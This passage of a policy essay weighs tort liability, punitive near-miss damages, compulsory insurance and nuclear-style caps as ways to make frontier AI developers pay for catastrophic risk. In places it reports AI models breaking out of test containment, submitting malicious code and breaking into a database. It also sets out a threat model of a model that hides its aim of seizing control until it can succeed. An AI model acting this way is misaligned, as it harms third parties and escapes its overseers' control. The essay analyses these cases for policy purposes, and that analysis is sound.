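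American law offers victims some support as well. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for carelessly giving them the magazine's seal of approval. Many states also follow a rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* that someone who agrees to do safety work for a client can owe a duty of care to third parties. The rule can apply if careless work made the danger worse, or if the client or the victim relied on the work. Someone killed by an engineered virus will rarely have relied on an AI assessment, but the developer may well have when it decided to release the model.

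It would be reasonable to judge assessors by what they undertake to do. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they had worked only from Anthropic's report, so nobody should treat their review as an inspection. An assessor that claimed to have tested a model's knowledge of viruses but had only read the developer's summary should be liable. Assessors would respond by adding long disclaimers, but also by describing their methods carefully, which would be more useful to courts.

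Making assessors pay for every danger they miss would go too far. If an assessor's tests catch 70% of dangerous models in the example, the expected harm from the rest is $24 million. A diligent assessor would have to charge more than that to break even, and a nonprofit that works without pay could not do the job. Under a negligence rule, an assessor would owe nothing for a danger that competent tests could not have caught. Legislators might also cap what a careful but mistaken assessor could owe, as long as the developer remained fully liable.

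Assessors can also cause harm directly. All four break-ins that Anthropic reported took place in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test run by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, though the institute reported that no harm resulted. If somebody had been hurt in any of these tests, a court would have had to decide whether the developer, the assessor or both should have kept the model contained. A developer therefore cannot assume that giving a dangerous model to an outside assessor transfers the liability to that assessor.

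### When no competent assessor exists

All of this assumes that somebody can do the assessment properly. In a letter opposing a related bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", with too few standards and resources. They had an interest in saying so, but people who want more oversight have similar doubts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers report good scores on tests of behaviour, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature.

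If a developer had no competent outside assessor, courts should ask why. If experts existed and the developer refused them access, the developer caused the lack of assessment and should not benefit from it. If the experts were merely busy, the Hand formula can help a court decide whether the developer should have waited for them. If nobody knows how to assess the danger, an audit could be worse than none, because it might lead a jury, or the developer's own managers, to believe that someone has checked it. Legislatures should not attach a presumption of care to such an audit.

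Even when nobody can reliably judge the risk, an auditor can verify facts, such as whether the company tested the version it later released, whether its monitoring was switched on, and whether managers saw the engineers' objections. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare to propose that frontier developers thoroughly document their safety work, because secrecy makes it hard to check their claims or to decide who is liable after an accident. Auditors could use such records to check these facts now. The records would also help researchers develop better ways to assess risk, which is why Cotra wants the evidence about risk to be public.

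This would help victims if a company broke its own rules, but much less if it kept good records, followed its procedures and released a model whose dangers nobody could measure. The company could then truthfully tell a court that it had hidden nothing and that no expert could have told it more about the dangers.

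## Harm larger than a developer can pay for

Victims cannot collect more than a developer has. A company with $400 million that causes $2 billion of harm loses $400 million, and it would lose no more if the harm were $200 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages a court would award. The threat of damages therefore only partly deters it.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how people act when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings liability for $100,000 exactly like one that brings liability for $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, just because it can lose no more than its assets. Once it has built the plant, it may also spend too little on safety.

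A developer that can't pay for the full harm may also skip testing. In the earlier example of a model with a 4% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, a strictly liable developer that can pay in full will spend an average of $24 million on testing and any safeguard to avoid $80 million of expected damages. If it owns only $400 million, its expected damages are 4% of that, or $16 million, so it skips the test. It needs at least $600 million before testing is worth the cost. This threshold is well below the full harm only because testing and any safeguard cost much less than the expected damages they avoid. If they cost $60 million on average, the developer would need $1.5 billion.

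Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. In the accident that causes a loss of 100, moderate care costs 3 and cuts the probability from 15% to 10%. A strictly liable company still pays for accidents that happen despite its care, so care reduces its expected payments by only 5% of its assets, and it will take care only if it owns more than 60. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so care reduces its expected payments by 15% of its assets, and it will take care if it owns more than 20. Negligence loses this advantage if a safeguard removes all the danger, as in the testing example.

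*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking to Shavell's when precautions cost money instead of effort. One reason is that a strictly liable company pays for precautions partly with money it would lose anyway in an accident. If the chance of disaster is 4%, this makes precautions only about 4% cheaper, so Shavell's ranking is probably the better guide to rare catastrophes.

### How large the harm has to be

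The largest frontier developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, so they could pay for a $2 billion accident, but a much larger one could still cause more harm than they could pay for. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, a figure that came up in Weil's interview with AXRP, although Weil noted that court awards tend to be lower. At $10 million each, 100,000 deaths come to $1 trillion, about the most a trillion-dollar company could pay. An epidemic that killed a million people would do $10 trillion in harm.

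Suppose such a company could remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing that epidemic. Doing so would be worth up to $100 million to society but would save the company at most $10 million in expected damages. The company would therefore reject a $50 million safeguard that it ought to buy.

A company's market value is also higher than the amount victims could collect, because it depends largely on future profits, which would shrink if the company's model had just killed a million people. The prospect of losing the value of their shares should still make shareholders more cautious. But customers and regulators would probably destroy much of that value even if nobody could sue, so liability adds less deterrence than one might expect from the company's size.

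A rich company might also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little. Courts can sometimes hold the parent company liable, which is one of several possible remedies Shavell lists. Another is to require a minimum level of assets, but this can exclude the wrong companies. For example, a chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage while its expected damage is only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out owners who could easily pay $100,000 for the risk they create. A minimum asset requirement could exclude AI start-ups in the same way.

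The threat of prison could influence managers whose company has too few assets for liability to deter it, though Shavell notes that criminal punishment is costly. Direct safety rules don't depend on the company's wealth, but their effectiveness is limited by what the regulator knows, and a company that follows them pays nothing for the remaining risk.

No court could award damages for human extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Weil groups extinction with disasters that would stop the legal system from working and disasters that would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

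### Charging for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes an accident that victims can sue over, and the accident could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the worse outcome. A near miss that harmed no one would not lead to these damages.

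Let r be the probability that a model causes a catastrophe too large to compensate, H the harm from that catastrophe in dollars, and q the probability that the model causes a smaller, related accident. The expected uncompensated harm is r × H. A court can charge the developer for it only when the smaller accident happens, so it must add (r/q) × H to each award. If r is 1 in 100,000, H is $10 trillion and q is 1%, the extra sum is $10 billion. Before release, the developer has a 1% chance of paying that sum, so its expected cost is $100 million, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

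The court also has to decide where the uncompensable part begins. Weil's paper uses a threshold of $1 trillion, but Weil told AXRP that courts should start with a low figure, because existing insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, and let developers prove that they can insure more. A developer that showed it could buy $100 billion of cover would face punitive damages only for the risk of harms above $100 billion. Ordinary damages would compensate for harm up to that amount.

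Punitive damages can be larger than a developer can pay. A trillion-dollar company could survive a $10 billion award, but one worth $5 billion would pay at most half of it. The award also grows as the smaller accidents become rarer, and would be $100 billion if q were 0.1%. The risk of extinction makes the sums much larger. Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion and the second, counting only the 8 billion people now alive, $80 billion. With q at 1%, the punitive award would be $8.1 trillion. A company that could lose only $1 trillion would face an expected penalty of $10 billion, about an eighth of the $81 billion in expected harm. That is still far more than it would face for those risks under current law.

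### Who would estimate the risk

Nobody knows r, so Weil expects each side to call experts and the jury to settle on a figure, much as juries now set damages for pain and suffering. The jury would decide what the developer should have thought the risk was when it trained and released this particular system, rather than how likely AI in general is to destroy humanity. How the system failed is some evidence of what the developer should have known, but Weil warns against reading too much into it.

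The estimates would be rough. If the jury believed that r was 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the award would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion, and AI experts disagree by much more than a factor of ten. Weil thinks this is tolerable as long as juries do not consistently estimate too high or too low, because the award a developer expects on average is what matters.

That defence works only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, but one jury in four awards $40 billion and the others award nothing. The average award is still $10 billion, but a developer with $20 billion can pay only half of the large award, so it pays $5 billion on average. Erratic juries therefore weaken the deterrent even if they are unbiased. Hindsight may also push their estimates up.

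One advantage of the scheme is that it could influence executives who think catastrophic risk is imaginary. They only have to believe that accidents happen and that juries will award large damages for them.

### The constitutional limit

Under current American law, punitive damages require malice or recklessness. Weil would allow them without either, so that even a careful developer would pay for the risk it took. Courts or legislatures could make that change, but the Constitution limits the size of punitive awards.

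In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned a Utah award of $145 million in punitive damages and $1 million in compensation against an insurance company that had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against its customers. The Court set no fixed limit, but said that few awards with a ratio of punitive damages to compensation above single digits would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. Where the compensation is already substantial, it said, the limit might be one to one.

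Suppose an AI accident does $50 million of damage and the near-miss formula sets punitive damages at $10 billion, a ratio of 200 to 1. Under a nine-to-one limit, a court could add at most $450 million. If the accident had a 1 percent chance of happening, the developer's expected penalty before release would fall from $100 million to $4.5 million. The limit weakens the scheme most when a small accident resembles an enormous catastrophe, which is the case Weil designed it for.

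The Supreme Court lets judges compare punitive damages with the harm a defendant's conduct could have done, as well as the harm it did, which seems to help Weil's argument. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not parties to the case. The million people who might have died in an epidemic are not parties. The court also treats the blameworthiness of the defendant's conduct as the most important factor in reviewing punitive damages, which makes them harder to justify against a blameless developer.

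A legislature could try to avoid these cases by creating a penalty for near misses, payable to the state. It would then have to deal with the separate constitutional ban on excessive fines, but setting the penalty in advance by statute would at least give developers fair warning. The lack of fair warning is one of the court's main concerns about punitive damages.

Paying the damages to the state instead of the victim would also avoid bad incentives. If a victim who lost $1 million could collect $10 billion, some people would try to get harmed, and a developer might pay a very large sum to settle before anyone else learned of the accident. Weil suggests sending part of the money to a fund for AI safety.

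### Removing the warning signs

A developer might prevent small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. Suppose it trains its agents to stay out of bank accounts. This halves the chance of a lawsuit, from 1% to 0.5%, but the agents are still just as likely to help cause an epidemic. If the court knows this, it will double the punitive award to $20 billion, and the developer's expected penalty will stay at $100 million. If the court still assumes that the chance of a lawsuit is 1%, the expected penalty will fall to $50 million. In both cases, the small accidents that could warn the public about the larger risk become half as likely.

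Weil replies that punitive awards should be larger when the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If an agent escapes from a test and wrecks a company's servers, better containment would have prevented the accident and might also prevent a catastrophe, so the punitive award should be large. If a chatbot tells somebody to take the wrong dose of a medicine, the remedy is more accurate medical advice. That would do little to prevent an engineered epidemic, so the court should award little or nothing in punitive damages.

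This weighting is sensible and removes most of the reward for cosmetic repairs, but it makes awards larger and less frequent. If only one in ten of the smaller accidents is closely enough connected to the catastrophe, the court must recover the whole $100 million of expected harm from events with a probability of 0.1%. Each award would then have to be $100 billion, which many developers could not pay. Courts would also need to know which precautions work against a catastrophe that has never happened.

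Some catastrophes may not be preceded by smaller accidents of the same kind. A model with the goal of taking control might behave perfectly until it predicted that it would succeed, so there would be no earlier accident for which anyone could sue. Punitive damages for near misses offer no protection against this kind of danger, however large the awards, because they don't deter a developer that expects no near misses.

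### Hanson's multiplier

Hanson's proposal in *Foom Liability* uses the same idea but doesn't ask anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The damages would be D = (M + H) × F^N. Here H is the harm the victims actually suffered, not the size of the imagined catastrophe. M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier above one, both of which policymakers would choose. N is the number of conditions on a list of eight that contributed to the harm:

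- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from somebody other than its owner

Hanson gives no values for M and F. If, for example, M is $10 million, F is 3 and an accident does $5 million of harm, the developer owes $15 million when none of the conditions is met, about $1.2 billion (81 times as much) when four are, and about $98 billion when all eight are. The attack on Hugging Face might meet four, because it involved a group of agents built on general-purpose models, California alleges that OpenAI monitored them badly, and they broke into someone else's database.

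A jury could probably answer these questions more reliably than it could estimate r. Developers would also know in advance how to reduce their liability, since with these figures they would cut the damages by two-thirds for each condition they avoid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more worried than Hanson about self-improving AI, said he could see such a regime helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

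A drawback of this simple formula is that every condition counts equally. A system that fights its owner for control seems far more alarming than one that can do a wide range of tasks, but both conditions multiply the damages by the same amount. Almost any modern agent would meet at least two of the conditions, so the formula would treat many routine accidents as partial near misses.

Hanson also designed the list for only one kind of catastrophe, an AI system escaping its owner's control, so it mostly leaves out misuse. If a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to make a virus that killed three people before doctors contained it, the attack would be a very near miss, but perhaps only one item on Hanson's list would count, the chatbot's wide range of tasks. Weil's formula would produce a large award if the jury thought that an epidemic had been likely. Weil's design is better for dangers that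 nobody thought to list, although Hanson's is better when a court cannot judge probabilities.

The constitutional limit is a problem for both. A multiplier of 81 is far above single digits, but a legislature that enacted Hanson's formula could call the result a statutory penalty and give developers notice of it. Hanson later added that money beyond the victims' share should go to a much more diffuse recipient. A public fund would be a natural choice.

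### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

Hanson and Weil would both require developers to carry liability insurance, so that a company could not escape liability by going bankrupt. Economists have studied what happens when governments make small, risky companies guarantee that somebody will pay for their accidents.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied oil and gas producers in Texas, four-fifths of which earned less than about $1.05 million a year. A small producer could let its wells leak, go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up. A 2001 Texas law required every producer to obtain a bond, in effect insurance that pays for the cleanup if the producer doesn't. Insurers charged more to companies with weak finances or bad safety records.

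The rule took effect over a year from March 2002, as each company renewed its annual licence. The regulator had assigned the renewal months and companies could not change them, so Boomhower could compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that the share of producers leaving the industry rose by about five to seven percentage points during that year, from a base of roughly 10%. The increase was largest among the smallest companies, with no measurable effect on the largest fifth.

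The environmental record improved at the same time. The number of orphan wells (wells whose owners left without plugging them) fell by 65% per lease that departing companies had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25% per lease. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

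The blowout figures are the weakest evidence because they cover the whole state and don't show which companies improved. The evidence on violations is more convincing. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) found that small drillers' violations fell noticeably after the law, while large drillers' did not change. Shavell's theory predicts this, since the large companies already had enough to lose. Part of the improvement came about because the companies with the worst records closed, and larger, cleaner companies took over most of their production.

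In 1988, the US government made owners of underground fuel tanks, including petrol stations, prove that they could pay for leaks. Several states then set up funds that covered every owner for a flat fee, typically $100 a tank each year, regardless of the tank's age or condition. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

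Private insurers charged according to risk. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) used records of about 236,000 tanks over 14 years to compare Michigan with Illinois and Indiana, which kept their funds. The share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states, as owners replaced or closed the tanks most likely to leak. This avoided over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million.

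A worse leak record in Michigan could not easily explain the result, because officials there had expected more trouble from their tanks than other states had. Installation dates were missing for over half of the tanks in Illinois and Indiana, and the economists had to estimate how many of those tanks were in use. A larger limitation for AI is that owners in all three states had cover, so the study shows the benefit of charging risky owners more but not whether having insurance is better than having none.

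Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines fail because small companies go bankrupt, and that safety rules fail because regulators cannot inspect every company. Checking that a company has an insurance policy is much easier than checking that it maintains its tanks. R Street's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* reports their estimate that leaks after the switch to private insurance were about 65% of the number expected without the switch.

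These studies are good evidence that financial guarantees can make small companies more careful about common accidents. A frontier start-up with $400 million and a model that might do $2 billion of harm is in much the same position as a small Texas driller. If it had to insure against the full $2 billion, and the insurer charged $80 million for an untested model but very little for a tested one, the start-up would pay for the test. A trillion-dollar developer would behave more like the large drillers, which could already pay for the harm they might cause and so did not change.

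The comparison holds only if insurers can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Insurers could price cover for fuel tanks because they could check a tank's age and material, and because thousands of tanks had already leaked. They have no such record for engineered epidemics. Shavell warned that compulsory insurance can backfire if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are. An electricity company worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of cover may spend less on training its nuclear operators, because its own money is no longer at risk and its premium doesn't depend on the training.

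## Insurance, caps and state funds in nuclear power and other dangerous industries

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but none could have paid for the worst possible reactor accident. Government scientists estimated in March 1957 that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Electricity companies and reactor makers wanted their liability capped, and Congress did so that September in the Price-Anderson Act. *Catastrophic Liability* treats nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, and the best-developed plan for insuring AI catastrophes borrows heavily from the act.

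### How the Price-Anderson Act works

People harmed by a U.S. reactor accident can draw on two layers of funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site must carry the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all large U.S. reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors participating, the two layers total $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge on the second layer can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, which is the most the industry can owe for one accident.

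Nobody has set aside the money for the second layer. Reactor owners pay it only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for all the money.

Above the cap, Congress decides whether victims receive anything more and where the money comes from. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident at one American site would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the second layer applies separately to each reactor. Congress would have to decide whether to cover the remaining $42 billion.

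The act channels liability to the reactor's owner. If a supplier's faulty valve causes the accident, the owner's cover still pays, and the victims do not have to work out which company was to blame. All other property and liability policies in the country exclude nuclear accidents. Insurers can therefore put everything they are willing to risk behind one policy per site, because the same accident will not also bring them claims from the valve maker and thousands of homeowners.

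After a severe release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, including the defence that it was careful, but only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Liability is then strict in effect, so the scheme covers even a danger that nobody could have discovered. The NRC declined to make this declaration after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, so claimants there still had to prove fault. Claimants must prove causation even when defences are waived. About 2,000 residents who blamed the Three Mile Island accident for cancers and other illnesses lost because they could not show that they had received large enough doses of radiation.

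The scheme dealt better with immediate losses. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says that insurers advanced living expenses to families who left the area, and that the families returned several thousand dollars when asked to send back what they had not spent. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of cover then available. No American reactor accident has needed the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

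### Who looks for the danger in a reactor

An owner must analyse how its reactor might fail to get a licence, and the NRC checks the analysis. The insurers also check the plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes regular inspections by specialist engineers from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that sells the liability policies. The pool sends its reports and recommendations to the plants.

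A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, belongs to the electricity companies. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice among them. The institute normally keeps its findings confidential, but when one company's managers ignored warnings, it showed those warnings to the company's directors and the NRC. The chief executive and the chief operating officer both lost their jobs.

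Liability gives an owner less reason to take care than this system suggests. If a plant with one reactor caused $16 billion of damage, its owner would contribute at most $165.9 million to the second layer, about 1% of the damage. The average premium for such a plant is about $1.1 million a year. The owner would lose much more by losing its licence, or from the accident itself, since a meltdown destroys an expensive reactor. The NRC also requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up the site. An AI developer has no equivalent of the ruined reactor, because its model would still work after one of its agents disabled a power grid.

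Critics of the act call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because it protects owners from part of the cost of the worst accidents. As a rough illustration, if a reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident costing $90 billion, the expected harm above the $16.3 billion cap would be about $737,000 a year, or two-thirds of the average premium for a single-reactor site. Few electricity companies could pay $90 billion, so removing the cap would help victims less than these figures imply. The cap may do more to encourage companies to build reactors than to make them run reactors carelessly.

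Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, probably sooner than through an ordinary lawsuit. The US Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, partly because Congress had promised to act if damages from an accident exceeded it. That promise does not oblige a later Congress to pay any particular sum.

### Space launches, oil spills and vaccines

A company that launches a rocket from the United States must carry enough insurance to cover the "maximum probable loss", which the Federal Aviation Administration calculates from information the company supplies. For harm to outsiders, this is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring, and the law never requires more than $500 million of cover. The government promises to ask Congress for money to pay claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, and the company is liable for anything beyond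 that. The promise lapses unless Congress renews it, and it excludes claims resulting from the company's wilful misconduct.

Unlike a flat sum, this arrangement matches the insurance to the risk of each launch. But the accuracy of the calculation depends on how complete the list of ways a rocket can fail is. Engineers can trace where debris would land if an engine shut down at a given height, whereas nobody can yet calculate the loss that a new AI model has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing. The launch law also leaves ordinary tort law in place for accidents within the country, so victims of a danger that nobody could have discovered would recover only where a court held the company strictly liable.

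The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, makes the operator of an offshore well strictly liable for spills, with narrow exceptions such as acts of war. The operator must pay the whole cost of removing the oil, but the act originally capped its liability for other losses at $75 million. The cap does not apply if the spill results from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. A fund built up from a tax on oil can pay claims that the operator does not.

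An operator that could not have known of a danger therefore still pays, but normally keeps its cap, while a reckless operator loses it. This combination is attractive because it compensates victims of unknowable risks and saves the heaviest liability for companies that ignored risks they could have found. However, it requires a trial over how careless the company was. In 2014, four years after the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. BP had already agreed not to rely on the cap, and it later settled with governments for about $20.8 billion.

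The law also made operators plan for the worst spill they could cause, but a duty to investigate achieves little if the regulator accepts whatever the company files. The regulator accepted BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico even though it listed walruses, which don't live there, among the local wildlife.

Vaccine makers are at the other extreme, because a public fund pays in their place. Congress created the fund for childhood vaccines in 1986, after the steep rise in vaccine prices that the California judges described in *Brown*. The money comes from a tax on each dose, now 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. A table lists injuries that are presumed to be caused by a vaccine if they appear soon enough after the injection, and people with other injuries can still try to prove the connection. Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless or could have known of the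 side effect. They must apply to the fund before they sue, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the law bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

The fund covers unknowable risks well but gives manufacturers almost no reason to look for them. Instead, the regulator requires trials before approval, and a national system collects reports of suspected side effects afterwards. This arrangement works tolerably well because doctors give millions of doses, so a pattern of rare injuries can emerge. A fund that relieved AI developers of liability would need a regulator at least as demanding, and a catastrophe might be over before any pattern appeared.

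Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that vaccination provides a public good and doubts whether governments should underwrite private AI risks that bring no such benefit. Vaccinated children protect their classmates, and a frontier model that finds flaws in widely used software may also protect strangers. But the same model may also be used to write advertisements, which offers no such protection.

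### Trout's plan for AI

Trout would apply the nuclear arrangement to a narrow class of "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define the class by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the weapon involved or the target, such as critical infrastructure. The developer would be liable for these events even if it had been careful and nobody could have discovered the danger. It could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the loss. Victims could not sue anyone else. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance. Ordinary law would still apply to everything outside the class.

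The plan includes events that could easily have been catastrophic, which makes it easier for victims of a near miss to recover damages, but only for their actual losses. It has nothing like Weil's punitive damages, so it depends on insurers to notice when a small accident indicates a larger risk and to raise the premium.

Trout gives several reasons for capping liability. Premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and AI may bring large benefits to outsiders. Developers cannot lose more than they own, so a cap far above their means, combined with compulsory insurance, would make more money available for victims' claims than unlimited liability does. Trout also expects a cap much higher than about $200 billion to make developers do less without making them more careful.

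The argument is sound for a start-up worth $400 million, because $200 billion of insurance would provide 500 times what the company is worth. But for a developer worth $1 trillion, a $200 billion cap would reduce the most it could lose by 80%. Trout wrote in 2024, when the leading AI start-ups were worth far less than they are now. A cap well above the means of the richest developers would have to exceed $1 trillion, and insurers could not provide that much cover.

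A legislature could avoid this by requiring a large amount of insurance without limiting liability above it. Insurers would not need a legal cap, because every policy has its own limit. A rich developer's insurance would then cover the first part of the loss, and the developer would pay the rest from its own assets. Trout's remaining argument for a cap would be that unlimited liability discourages work with large benefits to outsiders, which is also Ramakrishnan's reason for preferring negligence. Alternatively, a legislature could borrow from the oil law and cap liability only for developers that followed the safety rules and were not grossly negligent.

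Exclusive liability can also weaken customers' reasons to be careful. Price-Anderson channels liability to the company that runs the reactor rather than its designer. Trout would channel it to the AI developer, which is often more like the supplier. Suppose a power company gives an agent unlimited control of its switches against the developer's advice. The power company has less reason to be careful if only the developer can be liable. Trout replies that users have less power to prevent harm as models act more independently and developers come to know much more about them than users do. That is persuasive for an agent that escapes from its developer's own test, but less so for the power company. A rule could let the developer recover part of the damages from a reckless customer after the victims are paid.

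If legislators copied the second layer of the nuclear scheme for AI, each participant's share would also be much larger. Dividing $15 billion among 95 reactors costs about $158 million per reactor, but dividing it among five frontier developers would cost each $3 billion. For a $200 billion layer, each developer would owe $40 billion, which might bankrupt the smaller ones. But a developer that could owe $3 billion for a competitor's accident would have a strong reason to want its competitors to test their models properly.

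### When insurers reduce risk

Shavell's warning that compulsory insurance can backfire is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this tendency. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, but the company did not fund the research.

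The first step is to find out how far an industry's level of care would be from a sensible one without insurance. If companies already take proper care, insurance can only make them less careful. Customers punish a carmaker whose brakes fail, so insurers can do little to make carmakers safer. Insurers can do more when the victims are bystanders and the accident is too rare and terrible for managers to think about clearly. Frontier AI fits this description. Trout adds that developers are racing for customers, that each pays for safety research that also benefits its rivals, and that their founders tend to be optimists.

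Optimism matters because the developers most willing to release a dangerous model may be those that underestimate the danger most. Suppose releasing a model would earn $5 million but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, an expected cost of $10 million. A developer that estimates the risk correctly will hold the model back. A rival with a similar model that puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 will expect a cost of only $1 million and release it. If an insurer charged both companies $10 million, release would be unprofitable for the rival too, even if it still believed its own estimate.

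The second question is whether insurers will make the effort to reduce risk. They can charge careless customers more, make customers bear part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse cover. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives examples from car insurance, including devices that record how people drive and research into better headlights. But Trout also collects cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, encouraged box-ticking, or helped customers avoid liability by hiding information. An insurer that told an AI developer to keep its incident reports vague would reduce claims without making the developer's systems any safer.

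Trout concludes that a broad requirement for modest cover would do little for AI safety. In the earlier example, where a model has a 4% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, a $10 million policy has an expected payout of $400,000. An insurer would not spend millions investigating the model to save $400,000, but it might do so to avoid the $80 million expected payout on a policy for the full $2 billion. Trout therefore prefers a narrow requirement for very large cover, limited to the main developers and to the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude.

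Trout would also like one specialist insurer to provide this cover, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Competing insurers have little reason to fund safety research that their rivals can use, or to lobby for stricter rules that benefit the whole market. A single insurer would keep those gains, and its customers could not leave for a more lenient one. Under the plan, a developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer's own money would still be at risk and no outsider would be checking on it.

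The nuclear mutual is an encouraging precedent, but American electricity companies mostly had their own territories when they created it, so they lost nothing by telling one another how to run a reactor safely. Frontier developers compete for the same customers. They would be reluctant to show a jointly owned insurer how their unreleased models work, and they might use its rules to keep out new rivals. The insurer's inspectors would need to be independent of the members and bound to secrecy. Even then, five member companies might agree on a standard that suited them all. That risk is a good reason why insurance could not fully replace regulation, and Trout does not propose that it should.

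### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Insurers have no past claims from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so their guesses could differ by a factor of a hundred. For $10 billion of cover, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 implies an expected annual payout of $100,000, and 1 in 1,000 implies $10 million. Insurers charge extra for such uncertainty, so cautious developers might pay for risks they don't pose. If an insurer guessed too low, its customers could take large risks while paying low premiums.

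Losses are also harder to insure when they arrive together. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026) explains, in discussing cyberattacks, that insurance works best when customers' losses are unrelated. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with $10 million of cover and a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $100 million in a typical year and can plan for that. If every customer uses the same model and a single flaw affects them all, it may pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion all at once. The average is the same, but the insurer must hold far more capital, and customers must pay for it.

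Trout replies that insurers with no loss history can model causes instead. Nuclear insurers did this, and sold their first policies before any commercial reactor had harmed the public. They could study pumps, valves and pipes, estimate how often each would fail, and work out which combinations of failures would release radiation. AI has fewer parts that anyone can study this way. An insurer can examine a developer's containment, monitoring and weight security, and charge more where they are weak, but it cannot yet calculate how often a trained model will pursue an aim its developer did not intend. Causal modelling should therefore work better for an agent's escape through a badly configured network than for a hidden fault in the model itself.

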